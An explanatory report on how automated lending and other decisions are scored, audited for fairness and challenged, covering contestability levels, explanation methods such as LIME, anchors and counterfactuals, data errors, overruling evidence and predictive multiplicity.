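# Fairness audits and the technical grounds for challenging automated decisions

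## How automated decisions are made, checked and challenged

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from recorded data about them. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to filter job applications, and public bodies to award benefits or exam grades. People who challenge a bad result often dispute a fact, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. They can also dispute the statistics, because the system may have had no sound basis for its prediction about them even if all the facts are right.

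Finance offers the clearest picture of how common these systems are. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of the firms it surveyed already used AI. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reports from the same survey that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, including back-office work as well as decisions about customers. In Kenya, 256 licensed digital lenders have made 8.37 million loans worth over 150 billion shillings. The average loan is roughly 18,000 shillings, so it would hardly pay to have a credit officer read each application. Kevin Mutiso notes in an opinion piece, allAfrica's *Ai Already Decides Who Gets a Loan in Kenya* (2026), that no credit officer read 8.37 million applications.

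### From features to a refusal

In a hypothetical case, a woman who recently became self-employed applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates her chance of repaying at 0.47. The bank lends only to applicants above 0.50, so its software refuses her application without an employee looking at it first.

The model works from features, which are the recorded facts about her that the bank feeds into it, such as her income, existing debts, past payments and time in her current work. The bank wants to know whether she will repay, but nobody can observe that on the day she applies. The features are only evidence of whether she will, and they can be weak evidence even when every entry is accurate. Monthly income may vary a great deal for self-employed people, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, so the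 single figure in the file is an estimate.

The model uses the features to compute a score, a number that expresses how likely some future event is. Accion (2024), a nonprofit that advises lenders to poorer customers, explains in a guide that scoring is based on the idea that past behaviour indicates future behaviour "for populations with similar characteristics". A score therefore summarises how people who resemble the applicant have behaved, and its reliability depends on how close the resemblance is.

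Some scores are probabilities, like the 0.47, and others are points. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, now adds up points for twelve criteria to reach a total between 100 and 999, which banks combine with their own data. PwC Legal reports that the earlier version drew on about 250 data points, and that a consumer with no payment disruptions now gets 264 points for that criterion alone. The new score took effect on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) recorded that consumers soon complained to advice centres that their ratings had dropped from "very good" or better to "good", "acceptable" or lower, although their finances and payment habits had not changed. Complaints are poor evidence of how many people's ratings rose or fell, and PwC Legal warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable. Still, if the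 complainants describe their finances correctly, their ratings dropped because the formula changed.

Freiesleben and colleagues set out the last step, from score to decision, in a form that also shows where it can go wrong. Write $x$ for the applicant's true features and $p(x)$ for the probability that a person with those features repays. A lender that knew both could approve her whenever $p(x)$ exceeded its decision threshold, $\tau$, the score above which it decides in a person's favour. In practice it knows neither. It has the features on file, $\tilde{x}$, which may contain mistakes, and a model, $\hat{p}$, which estimates the probability from past cases. The decision it actually makes is

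$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (approve)} & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau, \\ 0 \text{ (refuse)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the self-employed applicant $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$ is 0.47 and $\tau$ is 0.50, and the result is 0.

Even a perfect estimate would leave mistakes. If 47 of every 100 applicants with her features really would repay, a bank that refuses all 100 turns away 47 good borrowers, and a bank that approves all 100 takes on 53 bad loans. Somebody has to decide how many mistakes of each kind to accept, and Freiesleben and colleagues call this an ethical decision for the decision maker. (The 0.50 keeps the arithmetic easy. A real lender would seldom accept nearly even odds of default.)

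*Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide for lenders, uses an example to show why the choice between one approval threshold and two matters. A lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and wants no more than 4% of its loans to go bad. In the example, women repay more often than men with the same score, so the lender could approve men who score above 60 and women who score above 20. A single threshold would hold the two groups to different standards of risk, but separate thresholds would treat men and women with identical scores differently, which laws in the United States and South Africa forbid or strongly discourage.

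People make other choices before anyone applies. They define the outcome the model predicts. In lending, a "bad" loan is commonly one that is 90 days overdue, which is a convenient stand-in for one that loses money. They also choose the features, the past cases and the type of model. In many firms, people are also involved after the model produces a score. AI tools now score business borrowers and draft the loan memo before bankers see the request, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that human involvement at this stage makes a challenge harder to frame, because the person may have misused a good prediction or corrected a bad one. They set this complication aside by assuming full automation, and the invented case is also fully automated.

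### Three kinds of data

A developer builds the model from training data. For a bank, this data is a set of past loans, each listing the borrower's features and whether the borrower repaid. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit those records.

A good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well, since a flexible enough model can reproduce the quirks of the cases it has seen. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training, but the terms for these cases vary. In the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "validation data" means cases that help to evaluate a trained system and tune its settings, while "testing data" means cases used for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Bankers and auditors often say "validation" when they mean the independent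 check. In this report, a validation set is a set of cases with known outcomes, kept out of training and used to check how well the system predicts. The nearest term in the AI Act is "testing data".

A developer who tries fifty settings and keeps the one that does best on a set of cases has partly fitted the model to those cases, so the model will look more accurate on them than it is for customers. An applicant who receives a validation report should find out whether the developer also used the report's cases to choose the settings.

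Accuracy on an untouched validation set is a reliable guide to accuracy in use, Huang and Grote explain, provided that the set is large enough and the people in it come from the same distribution as the people the system will be used to assess. The second condition is hard to meet in lending because, as Caire and Fernandez Vidal note, a bank cannot know whether a loan it never issued would have been repaid. If the bank has long refused people in the applicant's position, its validation set will contain few of them.

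A fairness set is a set of cases used to compare a system's decisions or errors between groups of people. It can be the validation set with an added column for sex, age or ethnicity. An auditor needs each person's group and the system's decision to compare decisions, and must also know how each case turned out to compare errors.

### What a fairness audit measures

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. In another of Caire and Fernandez Vidal's small examples, a lender approves 40 of 55 women and 30 of 45 men, which gives selection rates of 73% and 67%.

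Error rates take the outcome into account. A lender can err by refusing somebody who would have repaid or by approving somebody who then defaults. For each group, an auditor can ask what share of good borrowers the system refused and what share of bad borrowers it approved. The "bad rate" that lenders track is a different figure, the share of approved loans that fail. At TymeBank in South Africa, across 15,138 purchase loans, it was 6.4% for women and 8.1% for men. Caire and Fernandez Vidal infer from gaps like this that women face a stricter standard. That inference is shaky if it rests on the averages alone, because the women who apply might exceed the same standard by a wider margin. Comparing women and men with similar scores gives better evidence, and women had the lower bad rate in four of TymeBank's five risk bands.

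*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) applies both kinds of measure to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A simple statistical model, given no sensitive attributes, selected a disadvantaged ethnic and social group at 0.67 times the rate of the comparison group. Among people who repaid, it approved that group 16.5 percentage points less often. A neural network predicted default more accurately but lowered the selection ratio to 0.58. Leaving out ethnicity did not remove the difference, because other features can carry the same information. The US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026). Auditors need statistical methods to determine how large a fairness set must be for such gaps to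 be meaningful.

All of these figures are averages, and a good average can hide very bad treatment of a few people. As an invented example, suppose a bank checks its model on 1,000 past borrowers and finds 50 wrong predictions, an accuracy of 95%. If 20 of the borrowers were recently self-employed and 10 of the 50 mistakes were about them, the model is right about 96% of the time for everybody else but only 50% of the time for the recently self-employed. An audit by sex or ethnicity could miss this completely, because the recently self-employed may be spread evenly across those groups.

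The 95% also doesn't apply evenly to people with different scores. Most of a model's correct predictions tend to come from easy cases, far from the threshold. By the bank's own estimate, there is a 47% chance that the applicant at 0.47 would have repaid and that refusing her was therefore a mistake.

Huang and Grote give an example of a person who has better information about his own case than an average provides. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model may well be 95% accurate, but he has a specific reason to think he is among the 5% it gets wrong.

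Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) note in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* that a system can meet a group standard, such as equal results, and still be unfair to one person. They add that the adjustments developers make to even out results between groups can themselves be unfair to an individual, who has no way to detect this unless the provider discloses the adjustment. Conversely, a model may harm a group as a whole and yet have decided correctly about a particular member.

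### Explanation, recourse, audit and contestation

After the refusal the applicant could ask the bank for quite different things, which both scholars and companies tend to run together.

An applicant can ask for an explanation of an automated decision. The explanation gives the grounds for the result, for instance that her short record in self-employment lowered her score. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that this informs people without letting them test the result. Someone told that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the number, try other inputs or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

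If a bank refuses someone a loan, she could ask for recourse, which is advice on what she could change to get a better decision in future, such as applying again with two years of accounts. Recourse assumes that the past decision was valid, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) traces this assumption through the technical literature. Good advice is useful, but it is the wrong remedy for someone the bank should have approved in the first place, because it makes her responsible for overcoming the bank's mistake.

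Contesting a past decision means challenging it as wrong or unjustified in order to have it reviewed or reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast this with recourse, which is meant to turn a borrower who would not have repaid into one who would. A person who contests maintains that she would have repaid all along. Huang and Grote add that the two require different information. Advice for recourse must concern things she can change, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns characteristics she cannot, such as race or age. A bank also has little reason to hide good advice but may have several reasons to hide a mistake.

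An audit examines a whole system across many people and requires expertise and data that no single applicant has. It can provide evidence for an applicant's challenge, but it does not decide the challenge. Huang and Grote also point out that developers and decision makers must show that a model is reliable in general, while the person contesting a decision must find what went wrong in her own case.

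Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found no agreement on what contestability is. Some submitters wanted people to be able to challenge the training data or the algorithm's design. The narrower sense, in which people challenge an individual decision, suits the question of whether that decision should stand.

The submissions agreed more closely on the steps in a challenge. The person must learn that a decision was made and that there is a way to challenge it. They need some explanation, then a clear way to get the decision reviewed, either by the decision maker or by an outside body such as an ombudsman or a court. A new decision follows. Stewart lists the points at which this process fails: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons without evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum with no standards for when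 a challenge succeeds, or succeeds and nothing changes. British school-leavers lacked a forum in 2020, when the exam regulator Ofqual set grades by algorithm. According to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021), one of the main criticisms was that students had no process for appealing their grades. Ofqual dropped the algorithm after protests. The evidence a person can legally demand depends on the country and the type of decision.

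The self-employed applicant has found no false entry in her file and no sign of discrimination, which leaves her with technical grounds. Any of these might be enough to start a review but not to reverse the decision. She could argue that the model is unstable, because the bank could have built others with about the same overall performance, and some of them would have approved her. She could argue that the prediction is too uncertain, because an estimate of 0.47 may be too imprecise to distinguish from 0.50. Or she could argue that she falls in a sparse region of the data, where the bank has records of so few recently self-employed borrowers like her that it can hardly estimate whether she will repay.

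## What it takes to show that one decision was wrong

When the self-employed applicant says the bank was wrong to refuse her, she may mean that she would have repaid the loan. Or she may be making the weaker claim that people with her income, debts and work history repay often enough to meet the bank's own standard. Either claim can be true while the other is false, and they require different proof.

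Freiesleben and colleagues keep the claims apart by defining two kinds of correct decision. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the fact that the bank would like to know. Write $y = 1$ for a person who would repay and $y = 0$ for a person who would not. The normatively correct decision is then

$$d^* = y.$$

"Normative" refers here to the bank's own maxim, which is to lend to people who will pay it back. The maxim need not be a good one. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the person's features warrant, given how much risk the bank has chosen to accept ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge):

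$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x) > \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The actual decision, $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, uses the same threshold, $\tau$, but with the bank's estimate instead of the true probability, $p(x)$, and the features on file instead of the true features, $x$.

The bank knows only its actual decision, which was to refuse her because 0.47 is below 0.50. Suppose that 55% of people with her true features would repay. Under its own rule, the bank should then have approved her, so the refusal is epistemically incorrect. It may still be normatively correct, because 45 of every 100 such people default and she may be one of them. If the true figure is instead 44%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively incorrect if she is one of the 44 in every 100 who would have repaid.

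A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from $d^*$ and epistemically contestable if it differs from $d(x)$. Both tests hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer such tests because the two sides settle most disputes by negotiation, without going to court. A bank that is sincere about its lending policy should concede when somebody shows that it has departed from that policy.

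The tests do not cover complaints about the policy itself, such as an applicant's complaint that the threshold is too strict or a student's complaint that schools should not punish the use of AI in exams. A refusal can also be epistemically correct and still discriminatory if past discrimination has shaped the data.

### Errors somewhere nearby

An applicant who can prove neither kind of error may still be able to show that the system makes errors for people like her. Her decision is *somewhere contestable* if the system makes an epistemically incorrect decision for at least one combination of features within a small distance $\epsilon$ of those in her file. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate differs from the true probability for at least one such combination. These two conditions and the two kinds of contestability above make four levels.

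| Level | What the applicant would have to show | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never used |
| Epistemic contestability | People with her true features repay often enough to pass the threshold | Wrong entries in her file; disagreement among comparably good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The system decides wrongly about some combination of features close to hers | A counterfactual explanation or an Anchor that conflicts with a true rule of thumb |
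| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some combination of features close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a true rule of thumb |

If an applicant's file is accurate, an epistemic error in her own case means that her decision is somewhere contestable, because her neighbourhood includes her. A wrong decision requires a wrong estimate. Neither inference works in reverse. Normative contestability ranks highest because it gives the best reason to reverse a decision. It does not imply the levels below it, since a bank can turn away a good borrower without making any wrong estimate.

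Finding that a model is inaccurate somewhere shows almost nothing, since no model built from data matches the true probabilities exactly. People close to the threshold can also nearly always claim somewhere contestability, because the system's line between approvals and refusals rarely matches the correct line, and anyone who falls between the two gets the wrong decision. An applicant at 0.47 is close to the system's line, so there are probably some errors near her, but they may all be people the bank approved and should have refused.

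### What explanations can prove

Several popular methods explain a complex model's output by changing the input and recording how the output responds, without examining the model's internal workings. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas have described how a loan applicant could use such an explanation to challenge a decision. She compares the explanation with common sense about lending, and a clash suggests that the model is mistaken. To test how well this would support her challenge, Freiesleben and colleagues combine each method with a rule of thumb and assume, in her favour, that the rule is true.

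A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to somebody with an income of £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. They propose such explanations partly as grounds for contesting decisions, but observe that a counterfactual describes only the system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality".

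Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, on the German Credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan records with 20 features each. The tree, which was sixteen levels deep, refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It is hard to believe that asking for 38 more turns a bad risk into a good one. This counterfactual is an extreme case because the researchers searched all the refused applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision. The tree was also a poor model, correct 68% of the time on data in which 70% of the borrowers were good, so a bank would have made fewer mistakes by approving everybody.

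Continuity is the rule of thumb that people with very similar features should get the same decision. Suppose a bank refuses one applicant and approves another who is nearly identical. If the rule holds for these two people, at least one of the decisions was wrong. This is enough to support a challenge, but it does not show which decision was the mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues construct an artificial case in which the complaint is sound and the refusal is still correct. People differ in a single feature, $x$, which runs from 0 to 1, and the true probability of repaying happens to equal it, so $p(x) = x$. The threshold is 0.50. The bank's model gets the relationship badly wrong:

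$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5, \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bank refuses a loan to an applicant at $x = 0.20$, whose estimate is 0.40, and approves one for an applicant at $x = 0.26$, whose estimate is 0.52. Their true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26, so the bank should have refused them both. The refused applicant can truthfully say that the bank approved someone almost identical to her, and continuity does hold for the pair. But the bank's mistake was to approve the other applicant, so correcting it would not help her.

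Even a perfect system must give different decisions to some nearly identical applicants. If similar applicants always had to get the same decision, a chain of small differences could link the best applicant to the worst, and the bank would have to treat everyone along it alike. Sometimes the reason for the different decisions is obvious, as when a lender approves an applicant aged 18 and refuses one aged 17 who lacks the legal capacity to borrow.

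Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that imitates a complex model with a simple formula in the neighbourhood of one person. The software makes many altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

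where $f$ is the bank's model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ near her, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complicated formulas. The result is a short list of features with positive or negative weights. If the model bends sharply even close to her, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, there may be no simple formula that matches it well.

An applicant can check the signs of the weights against common sense. For the German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a positive weight of 0.0614, so asking for more money raised the estimate. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a larger loan in fact makes repayment less likely, the model is inaccurate somewhere. The proof requires the formula to fit the model closely enough that their average squared mismatch is smaller than the variation that the requested amount alone contributes to the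 formula. It also requires the features to vary independently in the altered copies.

A model can be wrong about the direction of a feature's effect and still make the correct decision. In the artificial case, a person at $x = 0.60$ has an estimate of 0.80. Near her, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability rises, but everyone within 0.1 of her should get a loan and does. Common sense about direction can also be wrong. Higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment.

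Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin devised anchors as an alternative to LIME in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is an if-then rule that nearly guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. They required the model to give the same output in at least 95% of the cases a rule covered. In one example, a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough for a model to predict a bad loan. They warn that rules may be longer for people near the decision boundary, so an applicant at 0.47 may get a longer one.

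Anchors can be compared with people's own ideas of a sufficient reason. Suppose a model refuses all but a fraction $\delta$ of the cases an Anchor covers, but a true rule of thumb requires approval for some of those cases. If the overlap makes up more than $\delta$ of the altered copies, the model must have refused somebody nearby it should have approved. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training cases with a low code for the checking account and a loan of more than 31 months. Freiesleben and colleagues assumed a rule that applicants with such long loans should be approved if their savings code was 3 or higher. Ten cases fell under both rules.

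If the rule of thumb is true without exception and covers the applicant, it already proves that the refusal was epistemically wrong, and she does not need the Anchor. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the rule does not cover the person. In practice, rules without exceptions are hard to find. For example, a very high salary is not a sufficient reason to lend if the applicant has heavy debts or an unstable job history.

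In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) question whether an explanation even gives a fair picture of the model, as all of this assumes. They consider every model the bank might be using that would give the applicant the decision she received. An explanation rules out some of these models, and they call it informative only if the rest form a simpler set, as measured by how well models in the set could fit random noise. For complex models, counterfactuals, Anchors, and LIME and related methods all fail this test. They pass if the developer vouches that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually, and methods like LIME also pass if the explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant. A counterfactual about the 1,382 loan is still true, but it reveals almost nothing about how a complex model treats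 anyone else.

Explanations have a better record at exposing bad models than at showing that one decision was wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts kept out of training. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. A bank that found something comparable in its credit model would have reason to distrust every decision, including approvals, but would still have to work out which ones were wrong.

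### Wrong entries in the file

A mistake in the applicant's data gives her a much better case. Her file may show an old employment status, list the same debt twice, or contain a court judgment against somebody with the same name. Suppose that, unlike in the original example, the file lists a car loan she has already paid off, and her score rises from 0.47 to 0.53 once the bank removes the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5 that the decision about her is then epistemically contestable, provided that the model's decisions are epistemically correct. With her true features, the model approves her, so $\hat{d}(x) = 1$. If the model is correct, the decision her true features warrant, $d(x)$, is also 1, but the bank's decision was 0. They assume that the model is correct for everybody, but the proof uses this assumption only at her corrected features, so she does not have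 to defend the model's treatment of other people.

Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a bank could dispute the estimate for her corrected features only by questioning the model it relies on. This is a strong argument about consistency, since a bank that lends to other customers at 0.53 can hardly call 0.53 unreliable when it helps her. It is weaker as an argument about the true probability, because a bank can sensibly use a model that it knows to be right only on average, and this estimate could be wrong. The error may even be systematic. If the bank's past records contained many debts that borrowers had already paid, the model learned how people *recorded* as having a debt behave, and it may misjudge people whose records are clean.

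The assumption also limits what else she can argue. If she relies on the corrected score of 0.53, she cannot easily claim that the model is too unstable or uncertain to judge people like her, because the bank can answer that 0.53 is then no more reliable than 0.47. She can present the two arguments as alternatives, but not as support for each other.

The error must also have changed the decision. If the correction had raised her score only to 0.49, the bank would still have refused her, and she would have no grounds for a challenge under the theorem. So she has to find out what decision the model would have produced from the correct data.

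A person has to find the error before she can challenge the decision, and counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find it. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it judges her debt-to-income ratio too high. The bank may have made a clerical error, used the wrong formula or relied on outdated figures. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have got her the mortgage, and she can calculate that hers is already below it, she has found the mistake. But the bank might as easily have given her a counterfactual about her savings. Such errors are more or less random, so nobody can choose in advance the explanation that will expose them.

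Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show people their records and ask whether they are correct. They say this guarantees that any error will come to light, but people overlook mistakes, even in forms they filled in themselves. Aisha would also need to see the ratio that the bank computed, because a wrong formula can produce a wrong ratio even when every entry she supplied is right. Still, Huang and Grote are right that checking the data directly is easier and more reliable than inferring a mistake from the model's behaviour.

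### Evidence the model never considered

An accurate file can leave out something important. Suppose the applicant has a signed two-year contract with a large client, and the application form has no field for it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact *overruling evidence* if it changes the epistemically correct decision. With $X$ for the features the model uses and $E$ for the additional ones, the condition is

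$$d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x, e).$$

They model this on a conversation between people. A professor who suspects a student of cheating will normally look at earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history if the student offers them. An automated system considers only a fixed list of features. Yaojun's thalassemia, which undermines the prediction that his vegan diet will make him tired, is the kind of evidence such a list can leave out.

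The applicant can accept everything the bank has done so far. She agrees that the data are right and that the model handles them properly, and argues only that they are not all the evidence there is. Behind this stands a principle from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with their Theorem 6, which compares a perfect model of $X$ with a perfect model of $X$ and $E$:

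$$\Pr(d_{X,E} \neq d^*) \leq \Pr(d_X \neq d^*).$$

On average, decisions that use the extra evidence are normatively wrong no more often than decisions that ignore it. If 47 of every 100 applicants with her features would repay, a bank that refuses them all makes 47 mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 100 have a long contract, and 30 of those 40 would repay, compared with 17 of the other 60. A bank that considers contracts approves the 40 and refuses the 60. It makes 10 bad loans and turns away 17 good borrowers, which is 27 mistakes instead of 47.

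The gain is an average, so the theorem supports a policy of hearing extra evidence but does not guarantee that a particular reversal will turn out well. In the example, 10 of the people with contracts default, and the bank would have been right about them if it had never asked.

The inequality also depends on the threshold. It counts both kinds of mistake equally, which suits a threshold of 0.50, but real lenders are more cautious. Suppose a lender with a threshold of 0.80 has 200 applicants, of whom 170 would repay. If it rates each applicant 85% likely to repay, it approves them all and makes 30 bad loans. Extra evidence then splits them into 100 people who repay 95% of the time and 100 who repay 75% of the time. The lender now refuses the second group, so it makes 5 bad loans and turns away 75 good borrowers, which is 80 mistakes in all. But a threshold of 0.80 implies that a bad loan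 costs four times as much as a lost good one, so the lender's costs fall from 120 units to 95. When the costs are unequal, the theorem holds for the total cost of mistakes but not always for their number.

The premise that the bank has a perfect model of the extra evidence is harder to satisfy, because the bank usually has no model of that evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this and conclude that the roles reverse, so that the applicant must explain why her contract changes her chances enough to matter, and the two sides negotiate.

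How much the evidence must change the odds depends on her score. Her 0.47 probability of repaying corresponds to odds of 47 to 53. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how common the evidence is among people who repay, divided by how common it is among people who default. At a threshold of 0.50, she needs a ratio of about 1.13, while an applicant at 0.20 would need a ratio of more than 4. Ordinary evidence can therefore justify a different decision near the threshold, provided that the 0.47 was right.

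An applicant will naturally send the documents that help her and withhold the ones that don't. Carnap's principle requires the bank to consider her contract, and it also requires the bank to ask about the client who has just left. A bank that accepted favourable evidence without asking for the rest would not be following the principle and could not rely on the theorem.

### Why nobody can check a refusal

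Because the bank never made the loan, nobody can know whether the applicant would have repaid it. If she borrowed from another lender and repaid in full, that would be evidence in her favour, but the other loan would differ in size, interest rate or date, and the evidence would arrive long after the appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore regard overruling evidence as often the closest anyone can come to proving a normative error. Even overruling evidence has limits, because an applicant who seemed certain to default may win the lottery and repay in full, which no evidence available on the day of the decision could have shown.

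The student accused of cheating can more easily show that the decision was wrong. She either cheated or didn't before the school decided anything, and a version history may come close to proving which. An error is hardest to show when a system predicts an event that the decision itself prevents, as when a bank refuses a loan or an employer rejects a candidate.

It also means that a lender's outcome records will show when it has been too generous but give little sign that it has been too strict. A bank finds out about its bad loans because the borrowers stop paying, but it never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues could report that their large decision tree refused 26.4% of the good applicants in the German test data because the data recorded how those people turned out, and a bank has no such record for the people it has refused.

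A refusal can be epistemically correct even when it probably turned away a good borrower. Suppose the lender with the threshold of 0.80 refuses an applicant whose true probability of repaying is 0.75. The refusal is epistemically correct, but there is a 75% chance that the applicant would have repaid. If a tribunal decided on the balance of probabilities, as civil courts often do, and reversed every such refusal, it would be replacing the lender's threshold with one of 0.50. That may be good policy, but it is an objection to how much risk the lender accepts, and it would apply to everyone with a similar score.

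Someone trying to prove that a lending decision was wrong therefore has to rely mostly on the epistemic standard, which uses $p(x)$ instead of $y$. Nobody can observe $p(x)$ directly either. It describes a group, and the bank can estimate it only from people with similar features to whom it did lend.

### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

The four levels rank reasons for overturning a decision, but Huang and Grote ask for less at the outset. They distinguish a *triggering standard*, for evidence that is enough to start a review, from an *overturn standard*, for evidence that is enough to reverse the decision. Their own account of contestability uses the triggering standard, under which the person challenging the decision has to show "a serious possibility of error". How much that takes depends on the legal framework or the customs of the field.

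There is good reason to keep the standards for review and reversal separate. An unnecessary review takes some staff time, but if a reversal is mistaken, the bank may lose the money it lends. A refused applicant also knows very little when she first complains, and most of the missing facts would come out in a review. If she had to meet the standard for reversal before anybody looked at her file, she would often need the review's findings to get a review.

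A triggering standard can also be too weak. If "error" includes normative error, the self-employed applicant's score of 0.47 is enough to show a serious possibility of error, but so is the score of everyone else near the threshold. It is just as common for there to be an error somewhere nearby. To pick out the cases that deserve attention, the standard should require an applicant to point to something specific. The German applicant who could have had a loan by asking for 38 more has done that, and a bank ought to look into it, although the explanation alone could not justify a reversal.

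Huang and Grote sort the possible faults into three broad types, though they don't claim the list is complete. One is an error in the data or the computation, as in Aisha's case. Another is a learned pattern that doesn't fit a particular person, as in Yaojun's. The third is discrimination, where counterfactual explanations are much more useful because the complaint is about how the system behaves. If a job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, that is direct evidence that the system counted his race against him. A complaint that the system was wrong about the world needs more than evidence of its behaviour.

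A person may still need more than the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness lowered the result and that it had no real bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same result might have had none.

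Someone challenging a decision would also have to get the right counterfactual. Many are true of any one decision, so an employer could disclose a harmless one, which Huang and Grote call "explanation hacking", a term they borrow. Asking for every suspicious counterfactual soon requires many tests. A system might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record. To rule this out, somebody has to test changes to the features in combination. With two yes-or-no features there are three combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

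The two papers also differ on what kind of dispute this is. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a setting in which both sides want the same thing, since a bank gains from lending to someone who will repay. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave for future work the question of who should provide the evidence in those cases. Huang and Grote treat contestation as adversarial, with the applicant bearing the burden of finding the mistake.

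That burden is heavier if nobody has told her what she must prove. Stewart recommends published standards and a system of precedents for appeal bodies that lack clear criteria. A bank could state, for example, that it will always recalculate when an entry is wrong, that the new result will stand if it crosses the threshold, and that a reviewer will weigh any income documents the form did not ask for. None of those rules would help the self-employed applicant if her file is accurate and she has nothing to add. She would have to show that 0.47 is a poor estimate of $p(x)$, which requires evidence from outside the model that produced it.

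## Model instability: when equally good models disagree about a person

An applicant who wants to show that 0.47 is a poor estimate can start with the models the bank might have used instead. Past data seldom point to a single best model. Two models can each be right about 95% of past borrowers but wrong about different people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that this can happen whenever models make any mistakes, and that it does not mean the developer did a bad job.

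### Why the data leave a choice

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) constructs a case in which accuracy cannot determine which model to choose. In lending terms, suppose a bank knows two yes-or-no facts about each of 100 past borrowers, and each of the four combinations of answers describes 25 of them. Borrowers with exactly one "yes" all repaid, and the rest all defaulted. The bank uses a linear model, which assigns points to each answer and approves anyone whose total is high enough. No linear model can get all four combinations right, but four different ones get three right, making each 75% accurate. Any two of these models disagree about 50 borrowers, and exactly one of the four is wrong about any given borrower.

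Models can disagree like this even when repayment is predictable. In this example, the two facts determine repayment completely, but a linear model is too simple for the pattern. A majority vote of the four models would be right about all 100 borrowers.

The number of mistakes limits how often two models can disagree, because when they give different yes-or-no answers about a person, one of them must be wrong. If the bank's model makes 50 mistakes about 1,000 past borrowers and an alternative makes 60, they can disagree about at most 110 people. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that a model with error rate $R$ and a competitor whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher disagree about at most $2R + \varepsilon$ of the cases. This limit applies to one competitor at a time, so a third model that makes mistakes about 60 other people could disagree with the bank's model about those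 60 as well.

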